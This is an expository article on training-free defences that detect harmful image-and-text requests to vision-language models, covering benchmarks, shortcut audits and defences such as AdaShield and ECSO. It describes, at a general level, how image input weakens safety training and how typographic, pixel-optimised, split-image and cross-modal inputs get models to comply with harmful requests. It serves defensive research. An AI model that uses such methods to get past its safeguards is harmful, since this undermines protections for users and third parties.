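# Training-free detection and localisation of harmful image-and-text inputs to vision-language models

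## What these defences protect, and what is asked of them

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, answer questions about charts and medical scans, and moderate online content. Developers train the language models inside them to refuse harmful requests, which is called safety alignment. Image input weakens this protection. A model that refuses a request written as text will often carry out the same request when part of it is given as an image.

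An inference-time defence works while the model handles a request. Training-free defences do this without training any weights. They suit an operator who runs a VLM but cannot retrain it because they lack data, computing power or access to the weights. Some only detect whether a request is harmful. Others also localise the threat by marking the region of the image that the decision is based on. What both kinds can achieve depends on how the VLM processes images.

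### One request, step by step

Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a bottle of sleeping tablets and asks, "Would anyone notice the taste of this in a drink?" The system cuts the photograph into small rectangles called image patches, and an image encoder turns these into vectors, lists of numbers that summarise what each part of the picture shows. Many VLMs use the image encoder from CLIP, a pretrained pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, that maps a picture and a fitting caption to nearby vectors in a shared space.

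The language model cannot use these vectors yet, because it works with vectors for words. A small network, the connector, translates them into visual tokens. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardAlign*, write the encoding and translation as zᵥ = G(Φ(x)), where x is the image, Φ the encoder and G the connector, which may be a single linear layer. The system joins the visual tokens and the question's tokens into one sequence, Z = [zᵥ, z₁, …, zₙ]. The language model, acting as the decoder, then produces the answer token by token, and each new token depends on Z and the answer so far.

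In this design, the decoder is the first component to process the picture and the question together. The encoder processes the photograph without the question, and the connector only translates the encoder's output. Any internal sign that the tablets and the drink belong to one plan can therefore appear only in the decoder's layers, where attention passes information between image and text tokens. A defence that needs to detect this connection must read those layers, run a second model over both image and text, or wait for the answer.

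### Why safety training on text carries over poorly

*MMAligner* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss of protection on 972 samples from MM-SafetyBench, a test collection that presents each request both as text alone and as an image with text. The table shows the share of unsafe requests that each model refused.

| Model | Text only | Image and text |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 41.6% | 0.6% |
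| LLaVA-NeXT (7B) | 30.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.0% | 49.8% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 76.2% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.0% | 57.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 69.0% | 46.9% |

To check whether the picture versions were simply vaguer, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash to compare the two versions of each request. Both judged the intent to be the same in at least 97% of the unsafe pairs. When the four open models did not refuse, on average 92% of their answers addressed the harmful intent fully or partly, so the models had mostly recognised the request and complied.

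Researchers disagree about the cause. Ye, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models*, attribute much of the problem to forgetting. Developers usually freeze the image encoder, then train the connector and the language model on image tasks. Without safety examples in that training, the earlier alignment erodes. Another explanation concerns where image and text vectors lie relative to each other and to unsafe concepts. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) proposes bringing image and text vectors closer together during pretraining. *Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) used unsafe keywords to define a region of unsafe concepts, and found that the visual tokens of successful attacks lay further from it than those of attacks the model refused.

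Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment that helps to decide between these accounts. They found the direction in each model's internal vectors that leads from harmless text requests to refused ones, then shifted the vectors for harmless image-and-text requests along it. The four open models refused 68% to 92% of these requests, compared with only 0% to 18% when the shift was the same size but at a right angle to that direction. The refusal mechanism therefore still works when an image is present, but harmful image-and-text requests mostly fail to trigger it. In Qwen2.5-VL, 92% of the harmful text requests lay on the refusing side of the estimated boundary, against 43% of their image-and-text versions. These results are evidence against forgetting as the full explanation, at least for these four models. They are also encouraging for training-free defences, which can trigger or read a mechanism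 that still works.

A second experiment, in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), separates the influence of the image from that of the words by testing ten recent models on every combination of eight image conditions and three kinds of question. When the question was openly harmful, the image hardly mattered for most models, and five of the ten refused more than 90% of the time under every image condition. When the question was harmless and unrelated to the image, nine of the ten refused fewer than 26% of requests that came with a harmful image. When a neutral question asked for the steps of whatever activity the image showed, refusal rates ranged from 10% to 93% for harmful scenes and from 62% to 100% for harmful writing in the image. Refusal seems to depend on text, including text that the model reads in the image.

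This appears to conflict with the table above, where adding an image lowered every model's score by at least 22 percentage points. The results probably differ because Li and colleagues left the harmful words in the question, while the paired requests in MM-SafetyBench put part of the meaning in the picture. Li and colleagues also chose their 472 harmful intents because models reliably refuse them as text, so the refusal rates probably make the models look safer than they are.

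Making models larger may not remove the mismatch. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) attributes it to pictures and texts containing different information, which a larger model would not change. That argument concerns linear mappings between the two and is not based on safety tests.

### Four kinds of harmful input

The simplest kind of harmful input is an image of a harmful scene, such as violence or a weapon. An image classifier can flag it without processing the question.

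Harmful writing inside the image is a request typed or drawn into the picture and sent with a bland question, so a filter that checks only the text box misses it. Models vary a good deal in how safely they respond. Zhu and colleagues found that the older LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 58.6% of the plain prompts in FigStep, a test set of this kind. Li and colleagues tested ten newer models, and all of them refused harmful writing more often than harmful scenes when the accompanying question was neutral.

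To make an optimised pixel pattern, the attacker adjusts pixel values until the image steers the model towards a harmful answer. This often relies on the model's gradients, which show how the output shifts as each pixel changes. The change to the image can be too slight for a person to see. Ye and colleagues explain that images are more open to this attack than text because pixel values vary continuously and in very many dimensions, whereas words are discrete. The pattern may also cover the whole image, leaving no obvious region to localise.

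The sleeping-tablet example belongs to the last kind, cross-modal harm. A pharmacist's website might carry the same photograph, and a cook might ask the same question about vanilla. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, describe such inputs as signals that look benign in isolation and turn harmful once the model fuses them. A good image filter and a good text filter, each checking only its own input, would both let this request through.

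Attackers also combine different kinds of attack. One method in Ye and colleagues' survey puts text, a generated harmful picture and a pixel pattern into a single image.

### Where a defence can act

Ye and colleagues define levels of access by what an attacker or defender knows about the model. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs. White-box access adds the architecture, weights and gradients. Grey-box access lies between them and may include the architecture or some intermediate features.

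An input defence inspects or changes the request before the VLM receives it. It may block the request, mask part of the image or add a safety instruction to the text. It needs only black-box access to the VLM, so an operator can place it in front of a closed commercial model.

A defence on internal states reads or alters the vectors inside the decoder while the model processes the request. Such a defence is white-box in practice, even if it needs no gradients, because the operator has to run the model and access its layers.

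A defence that acts during decoding changes which token comes next, for instance by favouring continuations with high safety scores. It needs the model's next-token probabilities and some control over the choice, which is less access than the full weights but more than many commercial interfaces offer. In their surveys, Li, Zhao and colleagues classify these defences as output control, while Zhang and colleagues classify them as internal adjustment. The access these defences need is a good reason to treat them as a separate category.

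A defence on the output checks the finished answer and blocks or rewrites it. This also needs only black-box access. It can help with cross-modal harm because a harmful answer often states explicitly what the image and the question only implied together. However, the VLM must generate the whole answer first, and the user then has to wait for the check as well.

### What "training-free" and "model-agnostic" can hide

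*Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) sorts defences by whether and when they change the model's parameters. Training-time defences change them before deployment, test-time adaptation changes them while the model is in use, and training-free defences leave them unchanged. The overview concerns CLIP as an image classifier under pixel attacks, but the distinction also applies here.

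A defence can avoid training the VLM and still rely on a helper model trained for the purpose. Li, Zhao and colleagues, for example, list a decoding method as "training-free" although it uses a learned safety reward model. On a strict definition, a defence is training-free only if no weights were trained for it, in the VLM or in a helper model. It may still use existing models that were pretrained for other purposes, and thresholds set on data.

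"Model-agnostic" can also be used loosely, to mean that researchers can repeat the method on any open model, or strictly, to mean that the defence works with any VLM without access to its weights or internal states. Results on many open models support only the loose claim.

Zhu and colleagues present GuardAlign as training-free, and no weights change, but it still relies on CLIP as an auxiliary model, a predefined list of unsafe categories to compare image patches with, and a threshold of 0.42 below which a patch counts as unsafe. CLIP may misread a patch, the list may lack a category, and a threshold that suits one set of images may not suit another. GuardAlign also strengthens the decoder's attention to a safety instruction, which requires access to the model's internals. The full method therefore could not run on a closed model, and Zhu and colleagues report results on seven open ones.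 The patch detector alone could be used with a closed model because it examines only the image.

Such dependencies are typical. Of the eleven inference-time guardrails that Zhang and colleagues tabulate, three depend on extra models, seven on the VLM's internals, and one on both.

### Four goals that pull against each other

An ideal defence would detect harm that arises only from the combination of image and text, locate the threat within the image, work with any VLM in the strict sense, and add little time or computation.

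Filtering image and text separately takes little computation and works with any model, but it cannot detect harm that arises only from the combination of the two. An external check for such harm needs either another model that processes image and text together or an extra run of the VLM as a judge, and both add time. The VLM's decoder already combines image and question when it generates an answer, so a detector that reuses its internal states adds little computation. Such a detector cannot be used with closed models, because their internal states are not accessible.

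Localisation is harder when an image is harmful only in combination with the user's question. GuardAlign's detector can mark a weapon because a patch that shows one resembles an entry on its list, but this comparison ignores the question. No patch of the tablet photograph is harmful in itself, and a detector that marked every medicine bottle would flag many legitimate images from patients and pharmacists. Tracing an unsafe answer back to the visual tokens that led to it could take the question into account, but this again requires access to the model's internal states, and often extra computation.

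Zhu and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5-7B, undefended, took 37 minutes to work through the harmful questions of SPA-VL, a safety test set. It took 42 minutes with GuardAlign and two and a half hours with ETA, an earlier inference-time defence. Zhu and colleagues designed GuardAlign themselves, and they measured these times on one type of graphics card. GuardAlign, though faster than ETA, depends on access to the model's attention.

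### The basic measures

In a hypothetical example, a detector gives each of ten requests, four harmful and six harmless, a score between 0 and 1, and the operator blocks everything above 0.5. The harmful requests score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The harmless ones score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05. The example assumes that the VLM answers every request that passes, and that it answers the harmful request scored 0.3 harmfully.

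- **Attack success rate** is the share of harmful requests that obtain a harmful answer. One of four does, so the rate is 25%.
- **Unsafe response rate** is the share of all answers on a test set that a judge labels unsafe. If refusals count as answers, one of ten is unsafe, which makes 10%. On a test set of harmful requests only, the same defence would score 25%.
- **False-positive rate** is the share of harmless requests that the defence flags. It blocks the one at 0.7, which is one of six, or about 17%.
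- **AUROC** is the probability that a random harmful request scores above a random harmless one. There are 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs, and the harmful request scores higher in 21 of them, which gives 0.875. A detector that guessed would get 0.5.

If the operator lowers the threshold to 0.25, the attack success rate falls to zero and the false-positive rate doubles to 33%. The AUROC stays at 0.875 because it depends only on the order of the scores. A high AUROC therefore does not show that a defence has a workable threshold, and a low attack success rate means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

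Refusal rates need similar care. A model that does not refuse has not necessarily given a harmful answer. In Zhang and colleagues' data, about 7% of the answers to unrefused harmful requests were off-topic. The verdicts also depend on the judge, which is usually another language model. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o as the only judge in their ten-model study, and caution that its biases may shift the absolute refusal rates, though comparisons within one model should hold.

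## Harm that appears only when image and text are combined

Harm scores give cross-modal harm an exact definition. Let h(x) be the score of an image x by itself, h(q) the score of a text q by itself, and h(x, q) the score of the two together. If the operator treats everything above a threshold τ as harmful, a request carries cross-modal harm when

h(x) < τ and h(q) < τ, but h(x, q) > τ.

The photograph of sleeping tablets and the question about their taste in a drink are harmful only when combined. The harmless parts can also all be images. Rashid, Dasu and colleagues (2026) found in *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* that recent models understand content split across several images but are less likely to refuse harmful content presented this way.

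### Why two separate filters fail

Suppose the operator runs an image filter and a text filter, and blocks a request when either score passes its threshold. The poisoner sends the same photograph as the pharmacist and asks the same question as the cook, so the filters give the poisoner's photograph and question the same scores as theirs. Any thresholds that let the pharmacist and the cook through also let the poisoner through, however good the two filters are.

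The operator could instead lower both thresholds and block a request only when both filters flag it. This rule separates the three requests because the pharmacist's question and the cook's picture each look innocent, while the poisoner's text and image both look slightly suspicious. But the rule doesn't check whether the two suspicions are related, and it is easy to find requests where that matters.

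### Four requests that no sum of scores can sort

A host photographs a dish and, in the accompanying text, mentions a guest's allergy and asks for a card inviting the guest to try the dish. The dish in the photo contains either peanuts but no shellfish, or shellfish but no peanuts.

| | Guest allergic to peanuts | Guest allergic to shellfish |
|---|---|---|
| Peanut dish | Dangerous | Safe |
| Shellfish dish | Safe | Dangerous |

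Each photograph occurs in one safe and one dangerous request, and so does each text. Suppose a detector scores the image and the text separately, adds the scores, and flags the request if f(image) + g(text) reaches τ. Write P and S for the two dishes, and p and s for the two allergies. To flag exactly the dangerous requests, the detector needs

f(P) + g(p) ≥ τ and f(S) + g(s) ≥ τ,

and to spare the safe ones it needs

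f(P) + g(s) < τ and f(S) + g(p) < τ.

Adding the first two inequalities gives f(P) + f(S) + g(p) + g(s) ≥ 2τ. Adding the other two gives f(P) + f(S) + g(p) + g(s) < 2τ. The sums are the same because each diagonal of the table includes every dish and every guest once. The four inequalities therefore cannot all hold.

The proof assumes nothing about f and g, so the sum would fail even if both were large neural networks with perfect knowledge of food and medicine. It would also rank the requests no better than chance. For the peanut dish, the dangerous request's score exceeds the safe one's by g(p) − g(s). For the shellfish dish, the difference is g(s) − g(p), so a detector that orders one pair correctly gets the other wrong. The same happens when the guest stays the same and the dish changes. Over these four requests, the AUROC of any additive score is therefore exactly 0.5.

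Other ways of merging two harm scores also fail if raising one score never lowers the result. Suppose the peanut dish scores at least as high as the shellfish dish. The detector has to flag the shellfish dish for the guest with the shellfish allergy. Replacing it with the peanut dish cannot lower the merged score, so the detector flags that dish too, although this guest can eat it safely. If the shellfish dish scores higher, the detector wrongly flags it for the guest with the peanut allergy. Blocking when either filter responds therefore fails, as does blocking only when both respond.

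The detector lacks a term that depends on the image and text jointly, for example one that is high when the allergen in the picture matches the allergen in the text. Some component has to receive both inputs, or at least a description of each, and compare them.

### When adding the scores is enough

If the second guest has no allergies instead of a shellfish allergy, only one of the four requests is dangerous, the one that pairs the peanut dish with the peanut allergy. Suppose the peanut dish scores 1 and the shellfish dish 0, and the text scores 1 if it mentions a peanut allergy and 0 if it does not. These simple scores pick out the dangerous request, because it is the only one that scores 1 on both.

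| | Guest allergic to peanuts | Guest with no allergies |
|---|---|---|
| Peanut dish | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Shellfish dish | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

A threshold of 1.5 flags only the dangerous request. The diagonals still have equal sums, 2 + 0 and 1 + 1, but this no longer causes a contradiction because only one cell must exceed the threshold.

Neither part reaches 1.5 alone, so this request meets the formal condition for cross-modal harm, like the earlier ones. The condition therefore covers problems that differ considerably in difficulty. When only one combination is dangerous, an operator could catch it by adding the scores of two ordinary filters, without a model that processes image and text together. The tablet request can be caught this way if the only other requests are the pharmacist's, the cook's, and one that shares neither its image nor its text.

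The solution stops working as the range of requests grows. If the guest with the shellfish allergy returns and the text filter also gives her allergy a 1, the peanut dish scores 2 for her and the detector raises a false alarm. Lowering her allergy's score to 0 would prevent the false alarm but let through the shellfish dish that could harm her. An operator who handles many kinds of pictures and questions will probably meet such cases, but a small test set may contain none.

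### Test sets whose parts are harmless alone

In *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2024) say they are the first to define the problem for vision-language models. One item in their test set, SIUO, pairs a picture of the ground seen from a rooftop with text asking the model to encourage exploring new worlds. A cheerful answer could push a suicidal person towards jumping.

In SIUO, an image is safe if it comes from social media or a user's own camera, has no adversarial changes, and shows no violence, pornography, discrimination or other explicit harm. A text is safe if it contains none of these and does not openly ask for help with anything illegal or dangerous. The team wrote 167 items by hand. They sometimes started with a danger and searched for a picture, and sometimes started with an everyday photograph and wrote a text that made it dangerous.

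Wang and colleagues produced another 102 items with the help of GPT-4o, which wrote 1,019 questions for 2,000 sampled images. GPT-4o-mini then answered each question without its image, and GPT-4o judged both question and answer. This left 964 questions, of which human reviewers kept about one in ten. The team also ran the items through the safety filters of two commercial services, which rated 94.76% and 95.96% of them as safe. A filter could therefore flag roughly one item in twenty without any understanding of how the image and text combine, though the team considers the filters overcautious.

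On the hand-written items, 13 of the 15 models tested at the time gave safe answers in fewer than 50% of cases, according to human judges. GPT-4V did best, with about 53% of its answers rated safe. Some models did better on the items that GPT-4o had helped to write. With GPT-4V as the judge, Gemini 1.5 answered 75% of these items safely, compared with 52% of the hand-written ones.

*Compositional Unalignment* (Lee, Shu and Xiong, 2026) gives more recent figures for two small open models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 26.3% of SIUO safely, and 69.5% after fine-tuning on 1,400 examples made for this kind of harm. LLaVA-1.5-7B went from 13.2% to 73.7%. A training-free defence cannot use this fine-tuning, but gains this large suggest that even small models can learn to respond safely to many of these combinations. Newer and larger models also fail in related ways. *Reading Scene States* (Wu, Cheng and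 colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on cases where the question did not ask for harm and the pictured scene supplied the harmful purpose. The models gave harmful help in 45.6% to 72.3% of these cases.

Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built SSUI in much the same way in *Safe Semantics, Unsafe Interpretations*. They took images from three public collections and had GPT-4o write a question and a step-by-step explanation of the danger for each. GPT-4o then removed anything in the question that repeated what the image showed. For the text-only check, DeepSeek-R1 answered the question without the image, and GPT-4o judged the answer. People made the final selection.

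Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o gave safe answers to 58.9% of SSUI items, Gemini 1.5 to 55.1% and Qwen2.5-VL to 50.9%. When Cai and colleagues added SSUI items as worked examples, the rates rose by about 20 percentage points without any training, to 80.9%, 75.5% and 70.7%. The share of useful answers also rose, so the models did not simply refuse more. But the published results cover only SSUI, so they don't show whether the examples make a model overcautious with ordinary requests, which an operator would also want to know.

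Both test sets use a language model to check the text, and it can miss hints. Lee and colleagues warn that in many multimodal safety benchmarks the question reveals the danger in the picture, so a defence that uses only the text seems to do as well as one that uses both text and image. They credit this observation to Hu and colleagues (2025), who built the test set VLSBench to keep the visual danger out of the text.

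Another limit of SIUO and SSUI is that all their items are dangerous, so a detector that flagged everything would get a perfect score. Measuring detection also requires harmless counterparts, which introduce other problems.

### Labels that follow the image

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, audited five public benchmarks that contain both safe and unsafe requests. They looked for unimodal shortcuts, which are patterns that let a detector find the right label from the image or the text alone.

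They began with a requirement on the labels. Let Y be the label, X the image and Q the question. A benchmark can test joint understanding only if

I(Y; X | Q) > 0 and I(Y; Q | X) > 0.

I(Y; X | Q) is the information the image X adds about the label Y once the question Q is known, and I(Y; Q | X) is the information the question adds once the image is known. If either is zero, a detector can ignore the corresponding input without loss.

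MSSBench fails this requirement. It pairs each question with a safe and an unsafe scene. For instance, a question about camera settings for moving trains appears once with a rail yard photographed from above and once with a picture taken on the track. Each of the 578 images in the audited portion appears with several questions but always has the same label, so memorising the images is enough to know every answer.

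Memorising does not help with new images, so Zhang, Qiu and colleagues also fitted linear probes. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's internal vectors, using weights fitted to labelled examples. For VSCBench and MSSBench, they fitted probes to the image tokens of Qwen3-VL-8B and SmolVLM2-2.2B. The vectors for these tokens cannot depend on the question because the question comes later in the sequence. They also tested all five benchmarks using simple colour statistics and no vision-language model.

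| Benchmark | Records | Distinct images | AUROC from colour statistics | AUROC from image tokens, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSCBench | 1,788 | 1,751 | 0.593 | 0.876 to 0.890 |
| MSSBench | 1,200 | 578 | 0.586 | 0.884 to 0.899 |
| MOSSBench (one part) | 76 | 76 | 0.895 | – |
| VLGuard | 1,558 | 999 | 0.989 | – |
| MMSafeAware | 1,452 | 445 | 1.000 | – |

In all five benchmarks, the image alone helps predict whether a record is labelled safe or unsafe. In MMSafeAware, colour statistics separate the two classes perfectly. The labels in VSCBench and MSSBench are harder to predict this way, but a probe without access to the question still ranks new images well.

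To test whether the question helped on these two benchmarks, the team fitted new probes with and without it. On new images, the question brought no gain in 12 of 16 settings, and the largest gain was 0.017 AUROC. Yet when the team replaced the question and kept the probe fixed, up to about a third of the probe's predictions flipped. A detector can evidently react to the question without getting better at finding harm, so a change in its output is poor evidence that it understands the image and text together.

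Detection rates also depend on how researchers split a benchmark into training and test records. If they split MSSBench by the wording of the question, 58.5% of its records share a photograph with a record on the other side of the split. On that split, a probe on Qwen3-VL's image tokens caught 88.0% of the unsafe test records at a threshold meant to flag 5% of the safe ones. When none of the test images appeared in training, it caught 29.9%.

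Some image-side regularities are intentional. VSCBench and MSSBench hold the question fixed and vary the scene, so noticing a dangerous scene is part of the task. After the audit, these benchmarks are still useful for testing whether a model reads the scene, but a high score does not show that a detector has connected the scene to the question.

### What a simple rule does to the leaderboard

Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, independently found a cruder shortcut in the chat-question part of MSSBench. Its safe images come from COCO, a standard collection of photographs, while its unsafe ones come from the web and tend to be larger. Labelling an image unsafe if its longest side exceeds 640 pixels gets 82.3% of the labels right. The colour test of Zhang, Qiu and colleagues scored near chance on the same benchmark because it did not measure image size, so a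 benchmark that passes one check for shortcuts may still contain others.

Barrios and Barrios compared the rule with seven commercial models and then made a corrected set of 88 pairs whose images match in size. The table gives the accuracy on each set.

| Model or rule | Original chat set | Corrected set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.4% | 92.0% |
| Image-size rule | 82.3% | 50.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 81.8% | 81.8% |
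| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 79.2% | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78.8% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 78.3% | 84.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.2% | 71.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 65.8% | 66.5% |

On the original set, only Claude Opus 5.5 clearly beat the rule, and it still missed 17.5% of the unsafe cases. On the corrected set, the rule fell to chance while the models kept roughly their earlier scores, so they had apparently not been using image size. The shortcut is a bigger danger for detectors with weights or thresholds fitted on MSSBench, because fitting can pick up whatever separates the labels. The corrected set still contains a weak shortcut, since a classifier that uses only file properties reaches an AUROC of about 0.60 on it.

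In HoliSafe, another benchmark Barrios and Barrios studied, models can use the text as a shortcut. Each safe request shares its picture with an unsafe one, so the picture alone isn't enough to tell them apart. But one model still reached an AUROC of 0.914 with the picture removed, and seven of the fourteen open models did better without the picture than with it. Barrios and Barrios also selected 150 pairs of simulated household scenes from MSSBench in which both scenes had exactly the same request. All fourteen models scored close to chance on these pairs.

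The same study also shows that a model can give a dangerous combination a higher unsafe score and still label it safe. Barrios and Barrios asked each open model whether a request was safe and recorded the probability of the answer "unsafe". For the question about photographing trains, Qwen3.5-2B gave 8.5% with the view from above and 26.9% with the picture taken on the track, still below the 50% at which the label changes. Over 600 pairs, this model scored the unsafe scene higher in 88.0% but labelled both scenes correctly in only 40.0%. Some of that difference is expected, because two correct labels are harder to get than one correct ranking. A better threshold would remove part of the rest.

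### The same photograph with two questions

Giving every photograph one harmless and one harmful question removes the image shortcut. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues did this using MOSSBench, a benchmark that tests whether models are oversensitive to safe requests. They found 198 photographs that occurred with both kinds of question, which gave 396 records. A detector that uses only the image scores exactly 0.5 on these records, because both records in each pair contain the same photograph.

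Probes with access to both the image and the question reached an AUROC of 0.939 on Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.907 on SmolVLM2-2.2B. These scores are not strong evidence of joint understanding, because probes did slightly better without the photographs. When the team replaced every photograph with a plain grey canvas of the same size and fitted the probes again, the new probes reached 0.9645 and 0.936.

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues removed every pair that contained any of 80 listed hazard words, and the probes without the photograph still scored above 0.97 on the remaining 133 pairs. The harmful questions also differed from the harmless ones in how they were phrased and what they referred to. Holding the image fixed had moved the shortcut into the text, so I(Y; X | Q), the quantity in the earlier requirement, had become zero.

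### A control that neither part can solve alone

To block both shortcuts, the team built 600 groups of four requests (2,400 records) from MSSBench. Each group pairs each of two scenes, one safe and one hazardous, with each of two questions, one asking for help with an action and one asking only for a description. For example, the images could show a fresh dish and a spoiled one, and the questions could ask how to serve the dish or what it looks like. Only the request to serve the spoiled dish is unsafe.

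The main measure is the share of groups in which a detector gives the unsafe request the highest score. A detector that uses only the image cannot exceed 50%, because it gives the spoiled dish the same score with both questions and must break the tie at random. A detector that uses only the text has the same limit, because it gives both dishes the same score when the question is the same. AUROC over all records would be less strict. With an image-only detector, the unsafe request can outscore both requests with the fresh dish and tie with the request to describe the spoiled one. Counting the tie as half gives 2.5 out of 3, or about 0.83.

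The team fitted linear probes to vectors from an intermediate layer of each model. For the third row of the table, they ran the model separately on the image without the question and on the question with a grey canvas, then concatenated the two vectors, so the model never processed the image and question together.

| What the probe receives | Qwen3-VL-8B | SmolVLM2-2.2B |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.468 | 0.433 |
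| Text only | 0.486 | 0.500 |
| Image and text, encoded separately | 0.930 | 0.859 |
| Image and text, processed together | 0.958 | 0.930 |

The control works as intended against single-part detectors, which all score 0.5 or lower. The probes on jointly processed requests do far better, so the models' vectors carry usable information about both the scene and what the user wants to do with it. It is less clear whether the models combine that information, because encoding the image and text separately gives most of the same improvement. Joint processing adds a further 2.8 percentage points for Qwen3-VL-8B, which is within the statistical uncertainty, and 7.1 points for SmolVLM2-2.2B.

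The additive argument explains how separate encoding can work so well. If u(x) is the vector for the image and v(q) the vector for the question, a linear probe on the joined vectors computes

w₁ · u(x) + w₂ · v(q) + b.

This has the form f(image) + g(text), with the constant b absorbed into either term. Because each group in the control has only one unsafe request, a sum of separate scores can pick out that single cell. The probe only has to learn to score hazardous scenes and requests for action highly. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues call the combination "additively decodable" in their supplement, but the link to the cell sums is inferred here from the arithmetic and is not a result they report.

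The control can therefore show that a detector uses both the image and the text, but not that it relates them to each other. A detector that had learned to flag any hazardous scene paired with any request for action could pass. With the allergic guests, it would treat a peanut dish as hazardous and the invitation as a request for action, whichever guest the host had in mind. The control may be even easier to pass because all the descriptive questions come from a list of eight. The team did not test probes on phrasings left out of the training data.

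A stricter control would use crossed groups like the one with two dishes and two allergies, where two of the four requests are dangerous. Within each group, a linear probe on separately encoded image and text could not exceed an AUROC of 0.5, however good the encoders were. A detector would have to compare the picture with the question to score reliably above 0.5.

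## Checking the request from outside the model

An operator with only black-box access can still check how the picture relates to the question. The operator can tell the VLM to look for danger before it answers, or describe the picture in words so that a language model can compare the description with the question. The operator can also inspect the finished answer. These defences come closest to being strictly model-agnostic.

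### A warning in front of the question

AdaShield, which Wang, Liu and colleagues published in 2024, adds instructions to the user's text and changes nothing else. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) gives the defended question as

Q̂ = P ⊕ Q,

where Q is the user's question, P the defence prompt, and ⊕ joins the two texts. The VLM receives the image together with Q̂. According to *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), P instructs the model to check both the image and the text for unsafe intent, refuse if it finds any, and otherwise answer normally.

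The static version, AdaShield-S, uses one prompt written by hand. In the adaptive version, AdaShield-A, a second language model repeatedly rewrites this prompt using a small set of malicious examples, which produces a pool of prompts for different kinds of attack. AdaShield-A then picks a prompt for each request from the pool by similarity. If nothing in the pool is similar enough, it can leave the request unchanged, which avoids some needless refusals. *ETA* (Ding, Li and Zhang, 2024) counts preparing the pool as training. AdaShield-A still meets the strict definition of training-free because no weights change, but it needs examples of known attacks.

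The static prompt could in principle catch cross-modal harm, because the VLM's decoder processes the picture and the question together. But the prompt adds no information about the picture, so a model that misses the peanuts in a dish when writing an invitation may also miss them when checking for danger. The adaptive version, AdaShield-A, may also skip the warning when the photograph and the question each look harmless, because such a pair is unlikely to resemble a known attack.

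*MMJ-Bench* (2024) tested both versions of AdaShield on MM-SafetyBench with six open models. The average attack success rate fell from about 22% to 3.5% with AdaShield-S and to 2.0% with AdaShield-A. This is a large effect for a measure that takes little compute, but the attacks were of the kind AdaShield was designed for, in which the picture shows or spells out the harmful activity.

### Answering with the picture removed

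ECSO, short for *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, builds on the observation that a VLM is often safer without the image. Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested five VLMs on 1,110 malicious questions, each paired with a harmless picture that the question did not need. Four of the five gave harmless answers only about 20% of the time with the pictures, but all five came close to 100% without them.

ECSO uses the same VLM for every step:

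1. The VLM answers the request as usual.
2. It receives its own answer together with the request and the image, and judges whether the answer is harmful. If not, the user gets the answer.
3. If the answer is harmful, the VLM describes the image with the user's question in view.
4. The VLM answers the question again from this description, without the image, under an instruction to be harmless and ethical.

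ECSO is black-box and requires no helper model, because the operator only needs to send the model several prompts. Gou and colleagues tested it on eight of MM-SafetyBench's thirteen scenarios. GPT-4 judged the answers, and people checked its verdicts. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of harmless answers rose from about 48% to 90% for pictures of harmful writing, and from about 49% to 86% for generated pictures with a written caption. (The undefended figures are averages calculated from the paper's scenario results, and they differ from the averages printed in the paper.) Part of the improvement came from removing the image. On the 1,110 malicious questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave 91.8% harmless answers with the full method, but 85.6% when it kept the image alongside the description.

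The second step is critical because the later ones run only if the VLM recognises its first answer as harmful. Gou and colleagues tested this on 1,000 answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B, half of them unsafe, and two of the five models classified more than 95% correctly. Those answers were probably easier to judge than many cross-modal ones. Instructions for breaking into a bank account look harmful by themselves, but to reject a friendly dinner invitation, the VLM has to connect the dish in the picture with the allergy mentioned in the request, which it failed to do when it wrote the invitation.

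### What a caption leaves out

Suppose a host uploads a photograph of noodles topped with crushed peanuts and writes, "My guest has a peanut allergy. Please write a card inviting her to try this." A safety check captions the photograph, then gives the caption and the text to a language model.

If the captioning model doesn't receive the host's text, it might write, "A bowl of noodles with vegetables and a slice of lime on a wooden table." This caption is accurate but doesn't mention peanuts. The language model receives it along with the text about the allergy, and approves the request. A better language model would probably do the same, because the caption omits the peanuts.

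The information measure from the benchmark audit shows how much the caption can lose. If the four requests with two dishes and two allergies are equally likely, the image X adds one bit about the label Y once the text Q is known:

I(Y; X | Q) = 1.

If the captioning model writes the same caption c(X) for both dishes, the caption says nothing about which dish is in the picture, and

I(Y; c(X) | Q) = 0.

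I(Y; c(X) | Q) cannot exceed I(Y; X | Q), because the caption contains only what the captioning model took from the image. Any check that relies on the caption must give both dishes the same result for the same guest, so it either misses the dangerous dish or blocks the safe one.

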